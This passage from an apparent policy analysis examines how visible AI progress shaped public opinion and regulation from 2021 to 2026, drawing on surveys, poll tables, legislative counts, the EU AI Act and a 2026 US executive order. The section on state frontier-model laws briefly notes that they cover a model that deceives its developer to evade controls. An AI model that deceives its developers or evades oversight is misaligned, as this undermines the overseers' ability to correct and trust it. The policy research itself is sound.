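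### Fear among regular users

Half an hour with ChatGPT may not have the same effect as months of using it at work. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers, roughly 7,500 of whom used generative AI in their jobs, in six rounds between December 2024 and March 2026. Users put the chance of losing their jobs to it within two years at 25 per cent on average, and non-users at 18 per cent. Among users, ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even within the same broad occupation and demographic group.

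Hours of use explain only part of the 7-point gap between users and non-users. The median user spent five hours a week with the technology, which at that rate corresponds to 1.6 points. Users also hold different kinds of jobs from non-users, and people in the occupations most exposed to AI were more afraid of losing their jobs.

Recorded job losses do not explain the fear, since Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI. They think workers learn what AI can do by using it and draw their own conclusions before anyone has lost a job. If so, fear can grow without the visible harm that preceded many historical laws.

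This was not an experiment, so the causation could also run the other way. Workers who expect AI to replace them have a good reason to practise using it, and a company that plans to cut staff may push them to do so. Fearing AI is also different from wanting it regulated. Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern without changing what people wanted the government to do.

The findings on use fit together better when the task is considered, because AI appears to reassure people when it helps with incidental parts of their job and to alarm them when it can do the main part. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, the more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and designing technology, which were often core parts of their jobs. The less fearful were more likely to use it for writing and critical thinking. The tasks in the British experiment, such as improving an email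 and judging an argument, resemble those of the less fearful users, whereas Anelli and colleagues deliberately showed people the core task of their own occupation. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly by randomly assigning people to use AI for either incidental or core parts of their job.

### Speed or unpredictability

People may also respond to uncertainty about where AI is going, regardless of how fast it is advancing. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They first asked respondents to rate how predictable AI's consequences for society were, on a scale from 1 to 7. Respondents then repeatedly chose between two proposals for regulating AI, a design called a *conjoint experiment*. The proposals varied randomly in whether they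 aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 points more often than those aimed at innovation. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it could not affect the choice. In the 57 per cent where the aims differed, the gap was about 12 / 0.57 = 21 points, meaning people picked safety roughly three times in five. The preference was stronger among those who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable, those who saw AI as risky, and those who expected it to affect them personally.

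The experiment randomized the proposals but not people's beliefs about AI. It therefore shows that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular, but it can't show that believing AI is unpredictable causes the stronger preference. People who dislike AI might call it both unpredictable and dangerous.

Unpredictability is also different from perceived speed. Computer chips improved quickly for decades along a path engineers had forecast, and a technology that changes slowly can still have unforeseen effects. Lundgren and Tallberg's result is closer to the psychologists' finding that people are wary of hazards they consider unknown, which the 1986 Harris survey on biotechnology also found. It also fits Polanyi's complaint about "undirected" change. Rapid progress in AI may matter to people mainly because it makes the future harder to predict. Researchers could test this by describing equally fast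 progress to two groups and telling only one that experts know where it will lead.

### Which kind of visibility changes opinion

The experiments asked different questions, so their effect sizes are not strictly comparable, but the directions are.

| What people encountered | Worry about jobs | Wish to restrict AI or have government intervene | Wish for help for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates for job-threatening AI | Up when all dates are combined | No detectable change | No detectable change |
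| A pessimistic speech about jobs | More mentions of job losses | Up 6.7 points, gone within about two months | Up slightly, as after an optimistic speech |
| A video of AI doing the viewer's core task | — | Changed, apparently upwards | No change in support for redistribution |
| Half an hour of using ChatGPT | No change | Down 7 to 10 points | Up, mainly for retraining |

Stories of harm have the best-documented effect on demand for government action, although it is modest and short-lived. A demonstration may increase support for restricting AI more when it shows AI doing the viewer's own job, but the evidence for this is thin. Using AI can reduce people's support for limits, at least while they experience it as a helper. Giving people an earlier date for AI's arrival has the least effect. Because this is the only one of these treatments that varies speed alone, the most direct test of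 the speed explanation has the weakest result.

All of these experiments measure the effect of one additional message or experience. By 2024, people in the control groups had already been hearing about AI for more than a year, and many had used it. The experiments would not detect any change in views that this exposure had already caused, because the treatment groups had the same exposure. A single forecast or speech could therefore have little effect even if several years of visible progress had a large one. Only surveys repeated over those years can measure the total change, but without a control group they can't show how much of it AI progress caused.

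## Opinion on AI from before ChatGPT to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By summer 2023, 96 per cent of respondents to a Swiss survey had heard of it. Few technologies have become visible so suddenly, so the release is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how visible change affects opinion. Three research teams had surveyed people about AI in the year or so before the release, and in 2023 they asked new samples the same questions.

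### Before and after the release

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) asked Swiss adults which decisions they would accept from an AI system. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) presents the AIMS survey, which asked American adults whether AI might harm them or others.

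| Who answered | Before | After | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local officials, US | May–June 2022 (524 people) | May–June 2023 (504) | Government should regulate AI | 56% to 74% |
| Adults, Switzerland | January–February 2022 (1,514) | July–August 2023 (1,488) | AI decisions "not acceptable at all", averaged over seven uses | 24% to 30% |
| Adults, US (AIMS) | November–December 2021 (1,232) | April–May 2023 (1,169) | AI may harm "me personally" | 51% to 59% |

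The officials' answers changed most. Two samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about six points through chance alone. The Republican share also rose from 55 per cent in the first sample to 59 per cent in the second, which should have lowered support for regulation.

Support for regulation rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republican officials and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. Fewer Democrats could move towards supporting regulation, because most already did in 2022. As a share of those who had not favoured it then, the two rises were similar, at 44 per cent for Republicans (25 of 57 points) and 36 per cent for Democrats (9 of 25). Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the parties' shifts.

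This ceiling affects every measure of support for regulating AI, because majorities were in favour so early. More than half of the officials wanted AI regulated before ChatGPT existed. Support for regulating other technologies also started high. In 1986, for example, 77 per cent of Americans called strict rules for biotechnology necessary. Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect further substantial jumps in support as AI advances, but a second jump of 18 points would take the officials to 92 per cent, a level that few questions about government reach. From now on, stronger feeling about AI will probably affect how much people care about regulation more than how many want it.

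The officials' support did not change significantly for any of the fifteen specific policies in the survey, which included data privacy rules, safety requirements and a robot tax. Each official was asked about only five of the policies, which left roughly 170 answers per question in each year, so the survey could easily have failed to detect a shift of less than ten points. It should have detected one as large as the rise in general support. The pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' experiment had a similar result.

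The Swiss survey measured acceptance of AI, which is related to support for regulation but distinct from it. Respondents considered seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. The share who said only a human should decide rose from 18 to 26 per cent, although about two-thirds still wanted people and AI to work together.

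None of the seven decisions involved a chatbot. In both years the questionnaire's instructions were to think of AI already in use, such as voice assistants and facial recognition, and not of machines from films. The uses of AI that people became less willing to accept were therefore ones that ChatGPT had done little to change. Perhaps trying a chatbot and catching its mistakes made people doubt other systems; 45 per cent had tried ChatGPT by then. They may also have been reacting to what they had heard about "AI" in the meantime. University graduates, who are probably more likely to have looked into the technology, remained about as accepting as before, while people with less education became more critical.

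In the AIMS survey, the share of people who thought AI might harm future generations rose from 69 to 75 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and the share who thought it might harm people in the United States rose from 65 to 70 per cent. Fear of personal harm grew most, perhaps because it started lowest. The survey asked about slowing AI down only in 2023, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. The Sentience Institute, which ran the survey, reports in *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) that support for banning technologies that might lead to sentient AI grew between the two years. People also expected sentient AI to arrive sooner than they had in 2021. More people came to see AI as getting closer and as dangerous over the same period, as the speed explanation predicts, but the surveys cannot show that one belief caused the other.

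### Technology, news and warnings

All three surveys lack a control group, because no comparable public went through 2023 without hearing of ChatGPT. GPT-4, a more capable model, came out in March 2023. That same month, well-known scientists and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. The share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI also tripled. Someone who came to favour regulation that spring could have been responding to the improved technology, the letter or the news coverage.

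People learn about most technologies from the news, so the coverage that ChatGPT set off is part of how the change became visible. The warnings are different, because a respected scientist who says a technology is dangerous gives people a reason to want rules that they would not get from seeing it improve. If warnings caused most of the shift in opinion, equally fast progress without them might change opinion much less.

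Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) dates one of these surveys to 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In that survey, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited, almost the same as the 37 per cent a year earlier. By the week of 31 July 2023, the figure had reached 52 per cent. The release had no visible effect at first, and concern rose during the months of publicity, warnings and new models that followed.

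Most of those people had not used ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18 per cent of American adults had done so in 2023. Older people use ChatGPT much less than younger people, yet between the two surveys concern rose by 16 points among those aged 50 and over and by 13 points among those under 30. Personal use therefore can't have been the main cause. What people heard about AI probably mattered more, but the age differences don't show whether they had heard about its abilities or its dangers.

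### Concern since 2023

If concern about AI follows visible progress, it should have kept rising after 2023, because the models became far more capable and the share of Americans who used ChatGPT more than doubled. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the survey answers by age.

| Per cent more concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
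|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Aged 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Aged 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| *Have used ChatGPT (all adults)* | — | — | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |

The figure for all adults levelled off. The wording changed slightly after 2021, but the four readings since 2023 are within two points of each other, even though AI improved faster over those three years than almost anyone had expected. This is strong evidence that concern does not rise steadily with capability, but weaker evidence that progress left people unmoved, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could be terrified by 2026 and still give the same answer.

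Although average concern stayed flat, between 2024 and 2026 it rose by 16 points among people under 30 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots, so familiarity did not reassure them, contrary to what research on risk perception would suggest.

Expected job losses are a likely reason for the young people's worry. The share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 to 73 per cent in those two years, while the share among all adults rose from 64 to 71 per cent. But expecting job losses isn't enough to explain concern, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect them even as their overall concern fell. Many in that group may plan to retire before the losses reach them.

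### How many people think AI is moving too fast

Polls in 2026 asked directly about the speed of AI development. Nearly all of them asked people to judge the pace, and majorities called it too fast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead asked how the pace compared with people's expectations. In that poll, 51 per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 per cent said about as they had expected, and 8 per cent said more slowly.

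The January figures in the table come from a poll of registered voters. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the poll, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the exact shares. The February figures come from Gottfried and colleagues. YouGov (2026) ran the early May poll with the *Economist* and asked the same question again three weeks later and in July. The September figures come from the AP-NORC Center, as reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

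| Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | Too fast, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

YouGov's headline figure fell from 71 to 65 per cent in three weeks, but among people with an opinion there was no overall change, with the three YouGov figures at 71, 74 and 71 per cent. The answers in early May add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option, and they did have one later.

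The other pollsters worded the question differently, so we can learn little about trends by comparing their results. Fox News, for instance, asked about the *use* of AI, and a voter may be content with how quickly offices adopt chatbots but not with how quickly laboratories improve them. Still, the table shows no sign that the share of people who think AI is moving too fast grew during 2026, a year of exceptional advances.

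Shortly before the September poll, leaders of companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. In the poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Three years earlier, Pew had found Republicans much more likely than Democrats to say that science in general was changing life too quickly. The reversal suggests that people's answers partly reflect their view of whoever is in charge.

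### Demand for regulation in 2026

Two surveys found that most Americans thought the government was doing too little about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March for *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Of these, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent about the right amount, and 8 per cent too much. In October an Annenberg centre at the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 people for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), and 76 per cent said the government was doing too little.

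The centres used different samples and questionnaires, so their results don't show that demand rose by 11 points. Navigator Research repeated its own question, which makes its results a better guide. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who wanted more regulation rose from 60 per cent in December 2025 to 66 per cent in early October 2026, when only 12 per cent wanted less. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, as national polls often do, the margin of error on the change would be around four points, so demand probably did rise, but modestly.

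The share who placed AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose much more in the same surveys, from 7 to 21 per cent. One would expect this pattern when a measure of support is near its ceiling and people's feelings are growing stronger.

In Wlezien's terms, all of these questions measure relative preference, R, so the rise may partly mean that AI has outgrown the existing rules. Hatz and colleagues instead asked officials whether government should regulate AI at all, so the officials' change of mind is easier to interpret as a rise in P*, their preferred level of regulation.

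Party loyalty affects these comparisons too. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026, with Trump in the White House, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. Atkinson and colleagues would predict this change if people infer what government is doing from the president's party. But majorities of both parties wanted more regulation in the October polls.

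Many of those who want the government to act do not trust it to do so well. Two-thirds of all respondents in the Pew survey lacked confidence in the government. Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 per cent, followed by a new federal agency with 33 per cent, and AI companies and an international organisation with 21 per cent each. Californians gave La Porte and Metlay similar answers in the 1970s.

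Regular users of AI also want it regulated. In the October survey from Southern California, 73 per cent of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 84 per cent of people who used AI less than once a month and 76 per cent of those who never used it. In Haslberger and colleagues' experiment, using ChatGPT reduced support for limits. The survey figures are consistent with a small effect of that kind but can't confirm it, because people who dislike AI avoid using it.

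### How wording changes the result

In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters that May, 77 per cent said it was urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, with 40 per cent calling it extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent. Respondents could give these answers without ranking AI against inflation or health care, or agreeing to accept higher prices or slower service in return.

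Statements that invite agreement tend to produce the highest figures. In a supplementary AIMS survey in 2023, 72 per cent of Americans agreed that the safety of AI was one of the most important issues in the world. More than two years later, when AI was far more advanced, only 7 per cent of Navigator Research's respondents picked it as one of five priorities for their own government. In the same AIMS supplement, 48 per cent agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and 57 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI systems, so at least 5 per cent agreed with both.

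The tendency to agree makes single figures unreliable, but it distorts comparisons over time less. If an agreement question adds ten points to the true level of support in both 2022 and 2023, the difference between the years is unaffected. The rise among local officials is therefore more trustworthy than either year's percentage.

Forced choices also exaggerate how strongly people prefer safety to innovation. When Fox News asked voters whether AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation, 80 per cent chose protection and 19 per cent chose innovation. When the AP-NORC poll let people rate each goal separately, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was highly important, and about half said the same of technological innovation. Many people value innovation but give it up when they can pick only one goal. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment,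 where a proposal's aim was one of several features, respondents chose safety only about three times in five.

Polls about competition with China can make the public look eager or cautious about AI, depending on how the question is worded. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful, controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. Mentioning terrorists probably made the careful option more popular. In November 2025, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found that 69 per cent of voters worried that other countries were moving faster on AI. That question linked the danger to "America's long-term global security". The two results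 are compatible, since a person can fear falling behind and still want care. Neither poll measured how much of a lead over China people would give up for stricter rules.

The organisations that paid for these polls had a stake in the results. TechNet represents technology companies, which were trying to stop states from writing their own AI laws, and it publicised the finding that 75 per cent of voters wanted a single national policy. That same month, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found that voters opposed federal *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, publicised that result. A single national policy would probably require pre-emption in practice, but "a single national policy" sounds orderly, while "pre-emption" sounds like taking a power away. Most voters had probably never considered the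 question before a pollster asked.

Sponsored polls can still be informative when they allow a comparison between two questions in the same poll. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, reports that likely voters split almost evenly, 45 to 44 per cent, on what worried them more about government regulation of business in general, and the parties took opposite sides. On AI, they split 68 to 21, and majorities of both parties agreed, apparently fearing too little regulation more than too much. Any bias in the sample should affect both answers, so the contrast is good evidence that many people who dislike regulation in general make an exception for AI.

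### Speed and regulation in the same people

None of these polls reports whether the people who think AI is moving too fast are the same people who want it regulated, so two majorities of similar size are little evidence that the two views are linked. Suppose a single sample had given both the AP-NORC result on speed (64 per cent "too fast") and the Navigator result on regulation (66 per cent "more"). Those totals would be consistent with any of the following.

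| | Strongest possible positive link | No link | Strongest possible negative link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold both views | 64% | 42% | 30% |
| Want more regulation, among those who say "too fast" | 100% | 66% | 47% |
| Want more regulation, among everyone else | 6% | 66% | 100% |

A negative link between thinking AI is moving fast and wanting it regulated is implausible, but the totals can't distinguish a strong positive link from none. The AP-NORC poll asked the same 2,140 people about AI's pace and about how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control, so comparing each person's two answers would be a first step.

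The closest published evidence concerns pessimism about AI rather than the speed of change. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83 per cent of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it. The figure was 57 per cent among those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43 per cent among those who expected a very positive effect. The last group contained only about 90 people, so its figure could be off by ten points, but the gap between optimists and pessimists is far too large to be chance. This gap fits La Porte and Metlay's finding that expected benefits and harms mattered more to people than the amount of change.

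Democrats are more likely than Republicans both to say AI is advancing too fast and to want more regulation, which also suggests a link between perceived speed and support for regulation. But Democrats generally favour more government, and in 2026 they distrusted the administration in charge of AI policy. This could explain both answers, even if the pace of AI had no effect on their support for regulation.

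## From opinion to law: AI legislation since 2022

By early December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had passed no general law on *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems of their day, although most Americans had wanted AI regulated throughout that time. Political science research on how often public opinion changes policy suggests that such a delay is not unusual.

### How often policy follows opinion

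In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected questions that American pollsters had repeated word for word between 1935 and 1979. They found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly, usually by six points or more, and checked what had happened to policy up to a year after the later poll.

| What policy did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Moved in the same direction as opinion | 153 |
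| Moved in the opposite direction | 78 |
| Did not change | 120 |
| Unclear | 6 |

Policy followed opinion in 153 of the 231 cases in which policy changed, which gives the usual figure of 66 per cent. When cases without policy change are included, the figure is 43 per cent of 357. The lower figure is the better guide for a new technology, because inaction is the most likely disappointment for people who want a law. Policy followed opinion more reliably after very large shifts in opinion and on salient issues.

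Even 43 per cent may be too high for a typical issue, because pollsters mostly repeat questions about controversies already in the news, a criticism the sociologist Paul Burstein made in 2006. In a 2003 review of 30 studies, he had concluded that opinion often affects policy, especially when an issue is salient.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated the separate effects of support among middle-income people, support among people near the top tenth of incomes, and the positions of powerful interest groups. The well-off and the interest groups had substantial effects, while middle-income people had almost none. When 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it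 only about 43 per cent of the time.

Critics have mostly attacked the result for middle-income people. Their views correlated at 0.78 with those of the well-off, which makes the margin of error on each group's separate effect about 1.6 times what it would be if their views were unrelated (1/√(1 − 0.78²)). Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method badly underestimates the influence of the middle. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups were on the same side of about nine questions in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Gilens and Page replied that people who win only because the rich agree with them have no influence of their own. Neither side disputes that large majorities often fail to get the changes they want.

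State governments provide a better test of salience because we can compare all fifty on the same issue. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion on 39 policies in every state. States where more people wanted a policy were considerably more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Salience was one of the strongest influences on whether it matched.

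A majority can therefore favour regulating AI for years without legislators acting. Whether a law passes probably depends heavily on how much voters care and on who is organised against it.

### Counting AI bills and laws

Legislators took up AI quickly after 2022. The table's federal figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report. The federal figure for 2023–24 comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. BSA, a software trade group, counted the state bills up to 2024, and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted the state measures enacted in 2025. A dash marks a year without a comparable count.

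| Year | Congress | State bills introduced | State measures enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 bills introduced | About 35 | — |
| 2023 | 181 bills introduced | 191 | 14 |
| 2024 | More than 150 bills over 2023–24 on a narrower count, none enacted | Nearly 700 | 113 |
| 2025 | Take It Down Act becomes law | More than 1,000 | About 100 |
| 2026 | 11 bills clear committee over the summer | — | — |

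The trackers define an AI law differently. For 2023, the AI Index counted 49 state laws and BSA counted 14. Both recorded a steep rise in 2024, but a law that creates a study committee counts the same as one that restricts a company. The counts are also of little use for judging activity in Congress, where most bills on any subject die. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

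Most of the laws that passed were narrow. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. A Texas teenager campaigned for it after a classmate made fake nude pictures of her in 2023. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. California regulated companion chatbots in October 2025 after parents blamed chatbots for their teenage children's suicides. These laws fit the explanation based on visible harm, because each addressed an identifiable injury and passed within about two years of that injury becoming widely known. They also cost the industry little. A February list of federal bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) included similar measures, such as a ban on using AI to impersonate people to commit fraud.

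Proposals to regulate frontier models met much stronger resistance. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made them liable if they did not. Supporters cited polls showing that most Californians favoured it. OpenAI, Meta, Google, prominent investors and several of the state's Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

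Legislators in California, New York and Michigan responded with less demanding bills, which focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The bills would require large developers to publish plans for assessing and reducing risks. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act in December. By the middle of 2026 there were three state laws on frontier developers, according to *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. The California and New York laws require developers to report certain safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, but that the laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls.

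These laws bind the companies but mainly require disclosure. They do not let a regulator stop the release of a dangerous model. Public demand made it easier to revive the subject after the veto, and industry opposition influenced what the laws contained.

### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation in 2019. No disaster or public campaign had forced it to act, and officials were mainly extending the European Union's existing approach to product safety and data protection.

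The European Union's original proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. ChatGPT fitted this scheme badly because one model could write poems, screen applicants or give medical advice. National governments had already begun to draft provisions on general-purpose AI, and they agreed their common position six days after ChatGPT came out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, describes how the EU then "scrambled" to deal with generative models.

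The European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The compromise reached in December set two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. If training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025.

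The boom therefore changed what the law covered, but did not cause the law. Europe could respond to ChatGPT within about a year because it was already considering a bill, much as Congress added safety testing to a pending drug bill in 1938. Sudden visibility may affect legislation most when legislators are already working on a bill.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses of AI by more than a year. Public opinion does not explain the proposal, since Swiss surveys suggest that Europeans were becoming warier of AI. Companies had complained about the cost, and European leaders worried about falling behind the United States and China.

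### Washington's change of course

The American government tried to prevent AI regulation in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. That summer Republicans in Congress tried to impose a multi-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the AI politics newsletter Transformer, describes how Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz but abandoned it within a day. The Senate then rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Child-safety groups, musicians and Republican governors had opposed it, so AI companies faced organised groups with specific grievances as well as a vaguely disapproving public. In December Trump issued an order against state AI laws instead.

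In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to this announcement, most noticeably among officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also gives a security rationale in a summary, warning that models can find unknown software vulnerabilities and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help.

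On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under its voluntary framework, developers give the government early access to their most advanced models. Industry helped to weaken the order. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that the order also repeats the administration's view that excessive regulation must not stifle innovation.

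Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Four months after the order, the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

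Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals. The government used them to control an American company's products, which gave it a binding limit on frontier models without a new statute. Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order already relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. PYMNTS (2026) reported in *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* that technology companies had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and that some now missed Biden-style regulation.

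Public demand does not explain the timing well. Majorities had wanted regulation for years, and the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast did not clearly rise in 2026. The main cause seems to have been a leap in AI capability that alarmed security officials. This is a version of the speed explanation in which government specialists notice the change. Reactor rules tightened in a similar way before Three Mile Island. Public support may still have made the reversal politically safe.

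Congress moved more slowly. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party, according to Obernolte's announcement. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The new bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured it.

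By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Members of both parties now wanted to act, but the leaders' control of the calendar and disagreement over state laws were still obstacles.

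### How much AI mattered to voters

The November 2026 elections left Democrats with at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI-related job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

How salient AI was depends on the question asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two polls from October. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites another on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the exact result of NBC's exit poll.

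| What pollsters asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| Most important issue for your vote, in your own words (*New York Times*/Siena) | AI or data centres: under 0.5% |
| What drove your vote (Cygnal) | AI: 1% |
| Most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | AI: 3% |
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC, October) | AI data centres: 3% |
| How big a factor AI and data centres were in your vote (NBC exit poll) | Crucial or major: 56% |

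The free-choice question is the best measure of salience because respondents answered it unprompted. The exit poll named AI and data centres and let people call any number of issues major, so its 56 per cent result shows that most voters had a view on the subject, but not that this view changed many votes.

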